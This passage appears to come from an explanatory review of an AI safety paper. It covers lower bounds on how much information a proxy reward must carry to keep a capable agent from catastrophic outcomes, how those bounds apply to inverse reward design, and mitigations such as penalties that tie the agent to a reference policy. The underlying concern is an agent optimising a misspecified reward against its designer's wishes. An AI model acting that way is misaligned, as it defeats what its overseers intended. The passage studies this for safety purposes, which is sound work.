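The number q is the average true reward plus half the standard deviation, and it describes how well an agent would do by optimising a reward chosen without knowing the designer's wishes. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. When p is small, the proxy has to rank many outcomes correctly, because the designer can't know which will be achievable.

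The bound depends heavily on these numbers. If V = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. The paper argues that realistic cases are far worse, since describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracketed term reflects the information needed to find some safe outcome, which may be much less than a full description of one. The conclusion therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, and the paper doesn't estimate how rare they are.

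The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. IRD with linear rewards makes the opposite assumption. With four weights of ten bits each, 40 bits determine the reward of every trajectory. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, but the researchers argue that this doesn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments. The two approaches make different assumptions about how far human preferences can be compressed into a few features, and neither settles the question.

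When the theorem's assumptions hold, its bound applies to IRD. The posterior average can't contain more information about the true reward than the designer supplied. The bound also applies to planning for the worst case over a fixed set of sampled weights, because the lowest reward that any of them gives to an outcome is itself a fixed reward function.

One solution is to limit the agent. Another of the paper's theorems shows that, under a weak condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to it. ORPO and max-min apply a similar penalty, but with a reference policy instead of the uninformed one. However, a tightly limited agent can't do much that is new.

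The paper also suggests dropping the independence assumption by letting the designer update the proxy as the agent meets new environments. She then has to judge only the possibilities that arise, instead of ranking all of them in advance. The researchers leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. It would at least have helped Alice, who could have answered a question about lava as soon as her robot saw some.
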